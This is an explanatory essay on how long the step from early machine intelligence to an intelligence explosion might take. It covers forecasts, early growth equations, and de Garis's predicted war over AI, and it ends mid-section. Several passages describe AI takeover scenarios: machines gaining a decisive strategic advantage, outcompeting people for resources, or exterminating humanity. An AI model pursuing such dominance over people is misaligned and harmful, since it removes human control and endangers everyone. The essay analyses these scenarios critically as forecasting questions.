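# How long from early machine intelligence to an intelligence explosion, and what the length means for conflict between humans and AI

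## What the interval is and where it starts and ends

Artificial intelligence may at some point become good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement. The interval discussed here runs from early machine intelligence, meaning the first AI systems with broad, roughly human abilities, to a period in which AI capability grows explosively. Forecasters who take this prospect seriously estimate the interval at anywhere from months to decades. Its length matters because it determines how much time people have to notice what is happening, argue about it, organise and act. Some writers argue that an interval under about five years is too short for a dominance contest, a struggle over whether humans or machines hold power, but that a decade or more is long enough.

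People and institutions do not speed up when technology does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, illustrates the problem by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev. If people also thought and met ten times faster, only the dates would change. Since they would not, MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the century running at its usual pace with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They claim that people would make high-stakes decisions badly, but not that fast progress would be worse overall.

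Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describe three advantages of a longer interval. Safety researchers could work on something close to the real system instead of guessing at its design. Concern could spread through society until the world was doing perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Rival developers could catch up, which would keep the distribution of power roughly the same. A longer interval probably would help safety work, but its effect on conflict is less clear, because a public that had time to become alarmed could also split into opposing camps.

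### How AI could speed up its own improvement

Companies improve AI by buying more chips, devising better training methods and running experiments to test them. Much of this is intellectual work, and AI systems can do part of it. A better system does more of the work, or does it faster, so the next system arrives sooner and is better still. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, self-reinforcing growth in capability that this loop could produce. The mathematician I. J. Good coined the term in the 1960s.

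A loop of this kind can exist for a long time without mattering much. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary of the debate, wrote the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As long as people supply most of the effort, it grows only as fast as budgets and staff. Past a point that Bostrom calls crossover, the system supplies most of the effort, which then grows as the system gets smarter.

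Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes for a reading group on the book, uses Google to illustrate how far away crossover can be. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its own staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, they save 0.05% of their time and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast, which nobody would notice. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts, drove their cars and so on, a 10% improvement in everything might make the staff nearly 10% more productive, and the feedback would start to be noticeable.

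AI could be different because of how fast its contribution grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI research effort, once it matched the human total, would grow about 25-fold a year if current trends held. Efficiency gains in running models of a given ability would contribute a factor of ten, and additional chips a factor of 2.5. At that rate, the combined effort of humans and machines would be about thirteen times larger one year after parity. Progress would not necessarily be thirteen times faster, because ideas get harder to find and experiments take time and hardware. Most of the disagreement about the interval is about how much these limits matter.

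AI has already begun to speed up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in November 2026 that AI assistance had sped up progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company, to about 1.7 times its historical rate. This factor is called a research speed-up, meaning the rate of AI progress with AI help divided by the rate with human researchers alone.

### Takeoff, fast and slow

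Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last: a slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He distinguished them because the length of a takeoff determines which responses are feasible. A government would have time to draft a treaty during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it could use only what it had prepared beforehand.

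The meanings of "fast" and "slow" have shifted since 2014. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count takeoffs of up to several months as fast and those of a few years or more as slow. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on the subject, even the gradual scenarios now under discussion take years rather than centuries. A three-year takeoff is therefore moderate in Bostrom's scheme but slow in much later writing. Because two people who both predict a "slow takeoff" may mean lengths that differ by a factor of ten or more, it is safer to give a number of years.

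The term "human-level" is no better defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), collects eight definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for human-level AI. One requires systems that can do most economically valuable work, another requires systems that match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and another requires systems that automate nearly all AI research. Forecasts vary greatly with the wording. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. A machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do the work of every occupation, so much of the 69-year gap probably reflects how the questions were phrased rather than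 the researchers' considered views about the world.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Forecasters have mostly replaced "human-level" with narrower tests. In a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used the share of cognitive tasks that AI could take over. The forecasting group AI Futures Project bases its tests first on the staffing of an AI company and then on general ability, in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Others, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, use changes in the economy. AI Impacts gives Christiano's definition in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*.

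| Point | Start or end | Test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of tasks | Start | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020 | Open Philanthropy |
| Automated coder | Start | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Start | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Lifland and colleagues |
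| Human level on all tasks | Start or end | AI performs practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional | Open Philanthropy |
| Runaway research | End | Each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the one before | AI Futures Project |
| Superintelligence | End | AI leads the best humans by twice as much as the best humans lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |
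| Fast economic growth | End | World output doubles within a year, or grows by 30% a year | AI Impacts; Open Philanthropy |

An invented history shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose each of these events falls on 1 January:

- 2030: AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks.
- 2033: The first automated coder exists.
- 2036: AI reaches human level on all cognitive tasks.
- 2037: AI reaches superintelligence.
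- 2040: The first year in which world output doubles comes to an end.

The interval is one year from human level to superintelligence, four years from the automated coder to superintelligence, and ten years from the 20% mark to the doubling of output. A writer who thinks a dominance contest needs at least five years could use this one history to rule the contest out or to predict it.

In real forecasts, too, the length depends on where the interval starts and ends. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks would take three years, and that reaching superintelligence would then take less than one more.

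For an argument about conflict, the clock should arguably start when enough people believe in the danger to organise around it. It should stop when somebody, human or machine, has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The table includes neither moment, only the forecasters' stand-ins, which were chosen because a model can produce them. Forecasting those points accurately would not make them good stand-ins. The choice of points also affects policy. Sarma and colleagues report that participants' recommendations in war games held in 2024 varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and the lead time they thought they had.

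Economic output seems the most objective marker for the end of the interval, since statisticians already measure it. Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling, which requires growth of about 19% a year, before the first year in which it doubles. AI Impacts applied the same four-to-one ratio of doubling times to past growth and found only two apparent exceptions, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. Output estimates for those millennia rest on little data, so the record only mildly supports the expectation that growth speeds up through intermediate steps.

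*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that the test can also mislead about AI itself, because a small sector can grow quickly for years without noticeably changing total output. Suppose AI produces 2% of world output and grows tenfold a year while everything else stands still. Total output goes from 100 to 118 after one year and to 298 after two. No four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling, so Christiano's test would class this as a fast takeoff, even though AI grew at the same rate throughout.

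### Arrival dates and effects in the world

The date at which human-level AI arrives and the length of the interval after it are separate forecasts. Eli Lifland and colleagues forecast a date when they wrote in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland forecast a length in December 2025, when he gave a 30% chance that the step from automated coder to superintelligence would take under a year and a 60% chance that it would take under three years.

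People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree widely about how long the interval after it will last. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe now expect AGI very soon but expect it to take a very long time to transform the world. Cotra also notes that those with the earliest dates tend to mean something milder by AGI, which makes their takeoffs look longer than they are. In the invented history, calling the automated coder of 2033 "AGI" moves the arrival date three years earlier and lengthens the interval before superintelligence from one year to four, even though the events happen on the same dates.

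The two forecasts may still be linked. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, early arrival tends to go with a fast takeoff, partly because conditions that make automation powerful before the automated coder also make it powerful afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, is not sure this is right. If the first capable systems arrived later, they would have far more computing power available, and takeoff might then be extremely fast.

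A capability can also exist in a laboratory long before it changes anything outside. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists, when products and workflows come to depend on it, and when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security. Productivity rose across American manufacturing two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right. But AI may spread faster than electricity did, because software is distributed over existing networks (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable system could help with its own deployment.

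Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year. On the classic fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months while these fields hardly move, and then technologies that would have taken humans centuries appear in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop requires automating the physical production of everything AI runs on, so outsiders see the physical signs first, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, with research moving only somewhat faster than before or no faster.

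The public would get very different amounts of warning under these pictures, even where the laboratory dates agree. In *arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano expects weaker AI systems to have radically transformed the world before powerful AGI exists, so that any struggle over AGI takes place when everything is already in upheaval. As Christiano reads them, proponents of a fast takeoff picture a world that looks much like 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

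## The first mathematical estimates, 1959 to 2003

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, I. J. Good (1959) guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, give or take a factor of one and a half. It would then arrive between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. Once a good enough machine existed, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Good suspected that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was close to a critical size, in which case the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

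Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, settled on 1978 as the date and expected medicine and other sciences to make major advances every month from then on. He worried about conflict between machines, so he wanted only one, under United Nations control. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two to communicate by satellite and combine into a single machine.

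Later writers quote the argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good also thought the step from a machine with ordinary human abilities to an ultraintelligent one would be short, because twice the money would probably be enough. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

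This describes a mechanism but not how long it would take. A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, or take a long time to do it. Suppose each machine takes a year to design the next, and the successive improvements are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

### Solomonoff's equations

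Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, estimated the duration twenty years later. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from a machine with near-human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science. He allowed about ten years from there to a stock of machines that could match the whole community of computer scientists. Industry would need perhaps ten thousand copies, and the cost of computing was halving every four years. To find out how quickly the machines would then outgrow the community, he used two equations:

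dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines together. It starts at 1, the human community alone. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is yearly spending on machines, measured so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the human community in one year at starting prices. The constant A is (ln 2)/4, or 0.173, so that people alone double x every four years. By the time the machines match the people, c is 2 and x doubles every two years. Together the equations give

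dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, c becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff gave this time as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (The exact solutions are slightly shorter, at 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.) Cutting spending to a hundredth therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

His own forecast used R = 0.1. He projected that ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost $100 million by 2025, and he assumed spending of $10 million a year. At that rate, the community takes 5.3 years to double, 9.8 years to grow tenfold and 10.9 years to grow a hundredfold. The equation reaches infinity six weeks later. Halfway through, people would have had five years' notice and would have less than six years left, but the change would not yet look alarming because computing would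 be improving only about twice as fast as before.

Solomonoff did not believe the equations' prediction of infinite growth. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations have broken down, and these equations relied on computing getting cheaper through technologies that nobody had yet discovered. He instead estimated at least hundredfold growth in the 11 years. Adding the ten years before that period gives 21 years from the first human-level machine. However, the two periods overlap, because the equations begin with people doing all the research and the machines take 5.3 years to match them. A more consistent total is about 16 years.

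Solomonoff expected the main social effect to be shock. The previous hundred years had brought relativity, cars, aeroplanes, fusion bombs, lasers and computers, and a scientific community a hundred times larger might present people with as much in a single year. He did not think having more time guaranteed good decisions, though. People had had decades to consider nuclear energy and, in his view, had spent enormous sums on it for little of value. He hoped machines would explain each new technology in terms people could follow, and thought people would be foolish to use any technology the machines could not explain. He also hoped machines would predict the results of social policies. Since publishing a prediction can affect whether it comes true, someone would have to choose which prediction to publish or give the machine ethical guidelines for choosing. He did not discuss whether people might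 fight the machines, or fight one another over building them.

### The four-year sum

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought these ideas to a wider public in an essay for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If machines could match people, he had little doubt that more intelligent ones would soon follow. He reasoned that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads. Minds that ran such trials even faster would make a comparable leap, and each new kind of mind would arrive sooner than the last.

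Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, used this idea to calculate when computer power would go to infinity. In November 1996 he told the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists, that it would happen four years after computers doing research reached human equivalence. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes a fuller version and attributes the principle to Solomonoff, although the calculation is not in Solomonoff's paper.

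Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI researchers then take over, running on the computers they improve. Their first doubling takes two years. They now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the computers are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and less than a day and a half of the four years remains. If the researchers benefited from each improvement immediately, instead of waiting for the end of a doubling, the total would fall to 2.9 years. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) makes this calculation with an 18-month doubling and gets about 2.2 years.

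The sum is finite only if the work per doubling does not grow too fast, and Yudkowsky assumed that it does not grow at all. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the one before, the total is eight years. If each needs twice as much, every doubling takes two years and there is no explosion. The economist Robin Hanson had argued in the same exchange that becoming smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky answered that computers that speed up their own development would overcome any task, however its difficulty grew. But making faster computers is itself a task whose difficulty can grow. Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed an argument for assuming a doubling every two years of the researchers' own time.

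Yudkowsky also left out the time it takes to make things. For the eighth doubling, the researchers would have to design, manufacture and install new computers in under six days. Suppose instead that a doubling can never take less than six months:

2 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ½ + …

This sum has no limit, so computer speed never becomes infinite. After four years the computers are 16 times as fast as at the start, and from then on their speed quadruples every year. They become 1,024 times as fast after seven years instead of four, which moves the interval from below the five-year line to above it. More generally, Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time, which is the time it takes for one round of AI improving AI, shrinks towards zero.

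The calculation also leaves out extra capital. It assumes that the same researchers run on better computers, whereas Solomonoff's equations show how spending on more machines shortens the wait. Extra machines would also affect people. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which the machines take over more and more matter. He argues that in an outward explosion people would soon compete with the machines for resources and lose.

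### How quickly the doublings must shorten

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) tried to find out how much of the feedback is necessary for an explosion. He began by assuming that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially. If computers add knowledge in proportion to their speed, speed equals −1/t, where time t is negative and rises towards zero, and speed becomes infinite at t = 0. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's sum.

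Moravec called the assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. He weakened it and found, to his surprise, that computing power still became infinite at a finite date when it grew as the square of knowledge. When it was proportional to knowledge, growth was only exponential.

He located the boundary more exactly four years later. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, took the equation

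dx/dt = x^(1 + 1/n), with the solution x = (n/(n − t))ⁿ

which becomes infinite at t = n. Any exponent above 1 therefore gives a finite date, but it can be a remote one. If x is at first growing fast enough to double every two years, an exponent of 2 puts the date 2.9 years away, an exponent of 1.1 puts it 29 years away, and an exponent of 1.01 puts it 290 years away. With an exponent of 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. With 1.1, each is only about 7% shorter, and that is still enough to keep the sum finite.

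Doubling times can also shrink towards zero without having a finite sum. Moravec's example is dx/dt = x(1 + ln x), which produces a double exponential. It grows faster than any ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. Its doubling times eventually shrink like the terms of the series 2, 1, ⅔, ½, ⅖ and so on, whose sum grows without limit. When Moravec squared the logarithmic factor, x again became infinite at a finite date.

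The inventor Ray Kurzweil favored a model of double-exponential growth. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg (2010) quotes in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Kurzweil said a growth rate equal to the size of knowledge raised to a power above 1 was hard to justify in theory. He reasoned that a network with twice as many users serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of its size, so its total value grows as n log n. He also thought infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out growth faster than a double exponential.

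Neither reason is strong. The value of a network to its users may be a poor guide to the productivity of AI researchers. As for infinity, Sandberg points out that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, which only mark where the theories stop applying. An equation can likewise describe the years before its singular date well and fail near that date. Sandberg also objects that computing resources in Kurzweil's model grow at a fixed exponential rate, regardless of knowledge. If more knowledge led to more resources, the model would again have a singular date.

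For the length of the interval, it matters surprisingly little whether a singular date exists. These are the waiting times under four schedules that all start with a two-year doubling:

| Successive doublings, in years | 128 times the start | 1,024 times | About a million times | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, ½, ¼, … | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| 2, 1, ⅔, ½, ⅖, … | 5.2 years | 5.9 years | 7.2 years | Never |
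| 2, 1, ½, ½, ½, … | 5.5 years | 7 years | 12 years | Never |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 14 years | 20 years | 40 years | Never |

Someone who agreed with Kurzweil that there would be no singular date could still expect a thousandfold increase within six years.

The equations showed only what would follow if the doublings shortened in a given way. The starting figures of two and four years came from a period when people did the research, and nobody had measured how much harder each doubling was than the last. In a 1999 exchange about Moravec's equations, Hal Finney expected diminishing returns, along with losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Someone complained in reply that such exercises were an attempt to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. The equations also leave out human resistance. Solomonoff, for example, assumed that spending would continue at the same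 rate however alarmed people became. A ban or a war that interrupted spending would lengthen the interval, so the interval depends partly on conflict, even though later writers used it to predict how likely conflict was.

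## De Garis's predicted war over AI and the short-interval reply

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who tried to build artificial brains, made human resistance central to his forecasts, whereas the early equations had left it out. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he predicted that within two human generations AI researchers would learn to use enormous computing capacity in brainlike ways. He expected twenty-first-century politics to then revolve around whether humans or machines should be the dominant species. He called such a machine an artilect, short for "artificial intellect", and asked for a world conference on the subject.

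De Garis (2001) introduced the scenario of a war over AI in a draft of *The Artilect War*, which he published as a book in 2005. He set out the war's stages in order in a 2008 paper of the same title. He was himself working on the technology he feared. In 2001 he led a "brain builder" group at Utah State University, and by 2008 he was directing a project at Xiamen University in China, with four years and three million yuan to make an artificial brain out of 15,000 evolved neural-network modules. He wrote that the prospect of building something godlike filled him with religious awe, and that what might follow terrified him.

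De Garis expects people to divide over whether to build artilects. Those in favour, whom he calls Cosmists, think a human life of 80 years is puny beside a universe with a trillion trillion stars, and treat the creation of a higher being as a kind of religion for scientists. He expects commercial and military interests to help them, because artificial brains would become the world's largest industry and neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry could let the other build smarter robot soldiers.

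The opponents, the Terrans, fear that artilects might come to see people as pests and exterminate them. They think nobody could predict the behaviour of machines that engineers had evolved instead of designed, and that the Cosmists are risking everyone's lives. A smaller group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. Some Cyborgs hope this would remove the cause of the quarrel, but de Garis thinks it would alarm the Terrans even more. In Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he said that if a grain of sand's worth of computing atoms were added to a newborn baby's brain, the baby would no longer be human.

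### From household robots to a first strike

The 2001 draft predicts that about ten years later, millions of people will own robots that clean, teach and mind children. After a few years these models will seem old-fashioned and their owners will replace them, then replace them again a few years after that. Some owners will notice that each generation is closer to human intelligence than the last, and begin to ask whether this should go on. If a generation lasts three years, people will only have started asking this after six years and two replacements.

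De Garis describes what would come next. The right-hand column of this table gives what each stage takes for granted about the machines.

| Stage | What people do | What the machines must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | The public takes up a question that only technical specialists had discussed | Good enough to worry their owners, but less able than people |
| Parties | Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg parties form | Closer to human ability, but still under control |
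| Violence | Opponents assassinate company heads and burn robot factories | Unable to protect the people who make them |
| First strike | Terrans seize a world government and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs | Too weak to defeat the Terrans |
| War | Cosmists, who have been arming, strike back | Still too weak to decide the outcome |

At every stage of De Garis's scenario, the machines must be impressive enough to frighten people but too weak to overpower them. He gives no durations, but a world government must exist before the seizure of power can happen. In 2001 he thought one was unlikely within the next few decades, and in 2008 he thought one would probably exist by mid-century. He placed the war late in the century. The whole sequence therefore takes more than fifty years, far longer than the ten that the argument from timing requires.

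De Garis compared the dispute over AI to the one over who should own capital. Marx and Engels published the *Communist Manifesto* in 1848, and the Bolsheviks took power 69 years later. The comparison suggests that such movements take a long time to acquire armies. It gives less support to his prediction of a war, because the Soviet Union and the United States were rivals for four decades without fighting each other directly on any large scale.

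De Garis's figures for the machines also bear on how long people would have. He estimated that the brain processes 10¹⁶ bits a second, from 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each and ten signals a second per connection. A handheld device that stored one bit on each of a trillion trillion atoms, and switched each in 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, would process about 10⁴⁰ bits a second. (His figures multiply to 10³⁹.) Going from the brain's rate to 10⁴⁰ takes about 80 doublings. Under Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, 80 doublings would take 80 to 160 years. On Yudkowsky's schedule, where each doubling takes half as long as the last, they would take less than four years.

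De Garis extended Moore's law to predict that memory would store one bit per atom by about 2020, but he thought neuroscientists would need molecular-scale tools before they could explain how brains produce intelligence. Commercial memory was nowhere near that density in 2020. If it had been, whoever discovered the principles of intelligence could have immediately run them on a machine far more powerful than a brain, and the public would not have seen a long series of slightly smarter robots first. By 1990 de Garis had also argued that machines able to redesign themselves might reach a take-off point and surpass people very quickly. The war he predicted requires machines to approach human level slowly and then stay beatable for a while, and his own view of the technology gives little reason to expect either.

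### Why the Terrans would attack first

If the Terrans wait until artilects exist, they may lose any war they start. De Garis concludes that they would have to strike after they have organised but before the machines, or the Cyborgs, are too strong to beat. The Cosmists can follow this reasoning too, so they arm in advance, which gives the Terrans another reason to hurry.

Giulio Prisco, a supporter of building artilects, doubted that the Cosmists would start a war. Abbott (2012) reports in *Transhumanism's Dark Side* that Prisco thought education and civilisation were gradually making people gentler and more compassionate. That may be true of Cosmists, but in de Garis's scenario the Terrans start the war, because they are afraid and believe they are saving billions of lives.

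In de Garis's scenario, the Terrans reason that killing a few million Cosmists is better than risking everyone. Suppose that ten billion people are alive and that an attack would certainly prevent artilects. If the attack killed five million people, it would save lives on average as long as the chance that artilects would otherwise exterminate humanity was above 1 in 2,000. But de Garis also predicts that the war would kill billions. If it killed three billion, the chance would have to be above 3 in 10, so Terrans who believed his forecast would need to be much surer of the danger before they attacked. He avoids this problem by having them plan a quick purge, which fails because the Cosmists are ready. But to expect a quick purge, the Terrans would have to overlook preparations that the Cosmists had been making for years.

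### The forecast of billions of deaths

De Garis calls the predicted slaughter "gigadeath" and bases its size on a graph of deaths in major wars: 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War, 50 to 100 million in the Second, and billions in the artilect war. If the Second World War killed 75 million, the death toll of major wars doubled about every 21 years between 1815 and 1945, and continuing that trend gives 6.6 billion for a war in 2080. The estimate depends heavily on which wars are used. Extending the trend from the Napoleonic Wars to the First World War gives 2.2 billion, while extending the trend between the two world wars gives 56 billion, several times the number of people likely to be alive.

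The graph also omits data that do not fit its trend. China's Taiping Rebellion, which ended in 1864, killed perhaps 20 million people, about as many as de Garis gives for the First World War half a century later. Extending the line from 1815 to 1945 gives about 1.1 billion deaths for a major war in 2026, but no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, and the graph leaves out years without a great war. A war late in this century could kill billions, since nuclear weapons may already make that possible, but the graph is no further evidence of this and does not show whether such a war will happen.

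De Garis's evidence that people would split came from his audiences. At the end of his talks, he usually asked whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe it out. The audiences generally divided between 60/40 and 40/60, and he inferred that such an even division would make the war more bitter.

The votes suggest that the question of whether to build artilects divides people who have thought about it for an hour, but they don't support de Garis's claim that the division would turn violent. People who go to a talk about godlike machines are an unusual group, and they voted just after hearing de Garis describe the stakes. Having a view on whether to build artilects is also far from being willing to kill or die over it. De Garis himself noticed that most of the voters were, like him, highly ambivalent. An even split can come from an audience of ambivalent people as well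 as from two hostile camps, and only the hostile camps would look like the beginning of a war.

### Goertzel and the reply from timing

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has been de Garis's most frequent partner in this debate. *Between Ape and Artilect* (Goertzel, 2013) collects email conversations Goertzel held with futurists and scientists between late 2010 and 2012. In it, de Garis discusses cyborgs and whether God is an alien mathematician, and in another chapter he interviews Goertzel about what might become AI's equivalent of Sputnik. De Garis has said that they both see humanity as a stepping stone to artilects, but that he does not share Goertzel's optimism that artilects will rise peacefully.

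De Garis and Goertzel also mean different things by Cosmism. In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel (2010) describes it as a practical philosophy of exploring and enjoying the universe and seeking joy, growth and freedom for all beings. De Garis defines his Cosmists by their willingness to build a machine that might exterminate people, which someone who holds Goertzel's view could still refuse to do.

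Goertzel worries that expecting a conflict could help cause one. He bases this partly on "morphogenetic fields", a supposed physical influence between similar patterns, for which there is no good scientific evidence. But he adds that attitudes would affect the outcome anyway, through ordinary psychology and social life, which is plausible. For example, a Terran who has read that the Cosmists are arming has a reason to arm, even if the report is false.

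According to the short-interval reply, people might want to fight over AI but would not have time to. Before a war, Cosmists and Terrans would have to form parties, then raise armies, then plan an attack. If early machine intelligence led to an intelligence explosion within about five years, artilects could be invulnerable to attack before most potential Terrans knew that anyone could build them. An interval of ten years or more would leave time for all these steps.

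Goertzel himself forecast a short interval. Mind Matters reported in *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) that he expected human-level AI in five to twenty years and superhuman AI less than three years after that. Short intervals were not a fringe idea then or later. A 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Are We Close to an Intelligence Explosion?*, defined an intelligence explosion as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years.

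De Garis's dates have the same problem as his stages. In *The Hard Takeoff Hypothesis*, Goertzel wrote that extending current trends would put a technological singularity, a period of change too fast for people to follow, at around 2040 to 2060. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, the military scholar Ben Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade. If either is right, artilects could easily arrive before the war De Garis predicts for late in the century. If Zweibelson is right, they would probably arrive before there was a world government for the Terrans to seize. De Garis was still warning of an artilect war in an interview that the Lifeboat Foundation shared in June 2026.

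### Testing the five-year and ten-year limits

Whether five years is too short depends on how quickly people can act. Suppose they take two years to recognise the machines as a threat and four more to build an organisation that could fight. They would then need six years, so a five-year interval would be a year too short, while a ten-year interval would leave them four years to attack.

The calculation so far assumes that people start from nothing on the day early machine intelligence appears, and that they could still win a war up to the day of the explosion. Without those assumptions,

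spare time = head start + interval − recognition − organising − years lost at the end

The head start is the time between the beginning of the dispute and early machine intelligence. The years lost at the end are those before the explosion when the machines are already too strong to beat. All durations in this table are invented and given in years.

| Case | Head start | Interval | Recognition | Organising | Lost at the end | Spare time |
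|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short interval | 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Long interval | 0 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Dispute begins early | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Machines soon too strong | 0 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| A state with an army | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The limits work roughly as their supporters want in the first two cases and fail in the other three. Whether there is time for a war doesn't depend only on the length of the interval, since five years can be enough and ten can be too few.

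Nobody knows how long recognition and organising would take, so a sharp limit is misleading. If recognition takes anywhere from one to four years and organising anywhere from two to eight, with every value equally likely and no head start or lost years, the chance that people would be ready in time is 11% for a five-year interval, 50% for seven and a half years, and 89% for ten. On these assumptions, five years is a reasonable round number for an interval that is probably too short, and ten for one that is probably long enough. These figures measure only whether people would have time for a war, and they may well not fight one even if they do.

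When people become alarmed matters as much as how long the interval is. In Solomonoff's eleven-year case, the public would have more than five years left to organise if it became alarmed when the research community had doubled, but little more than a year if it noticed nothing until research had reached ten times its former scale.

De Garis's household robots would alarm people early, because owners would see each improvement at home. Progress inside a company's data centre would be harder for outsiders to see. But a company can update software overnight, while people replace robots every few years. People who can try each new system themselves may not need two product generations to become worried.

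### Disputes that begin before the machines arrive

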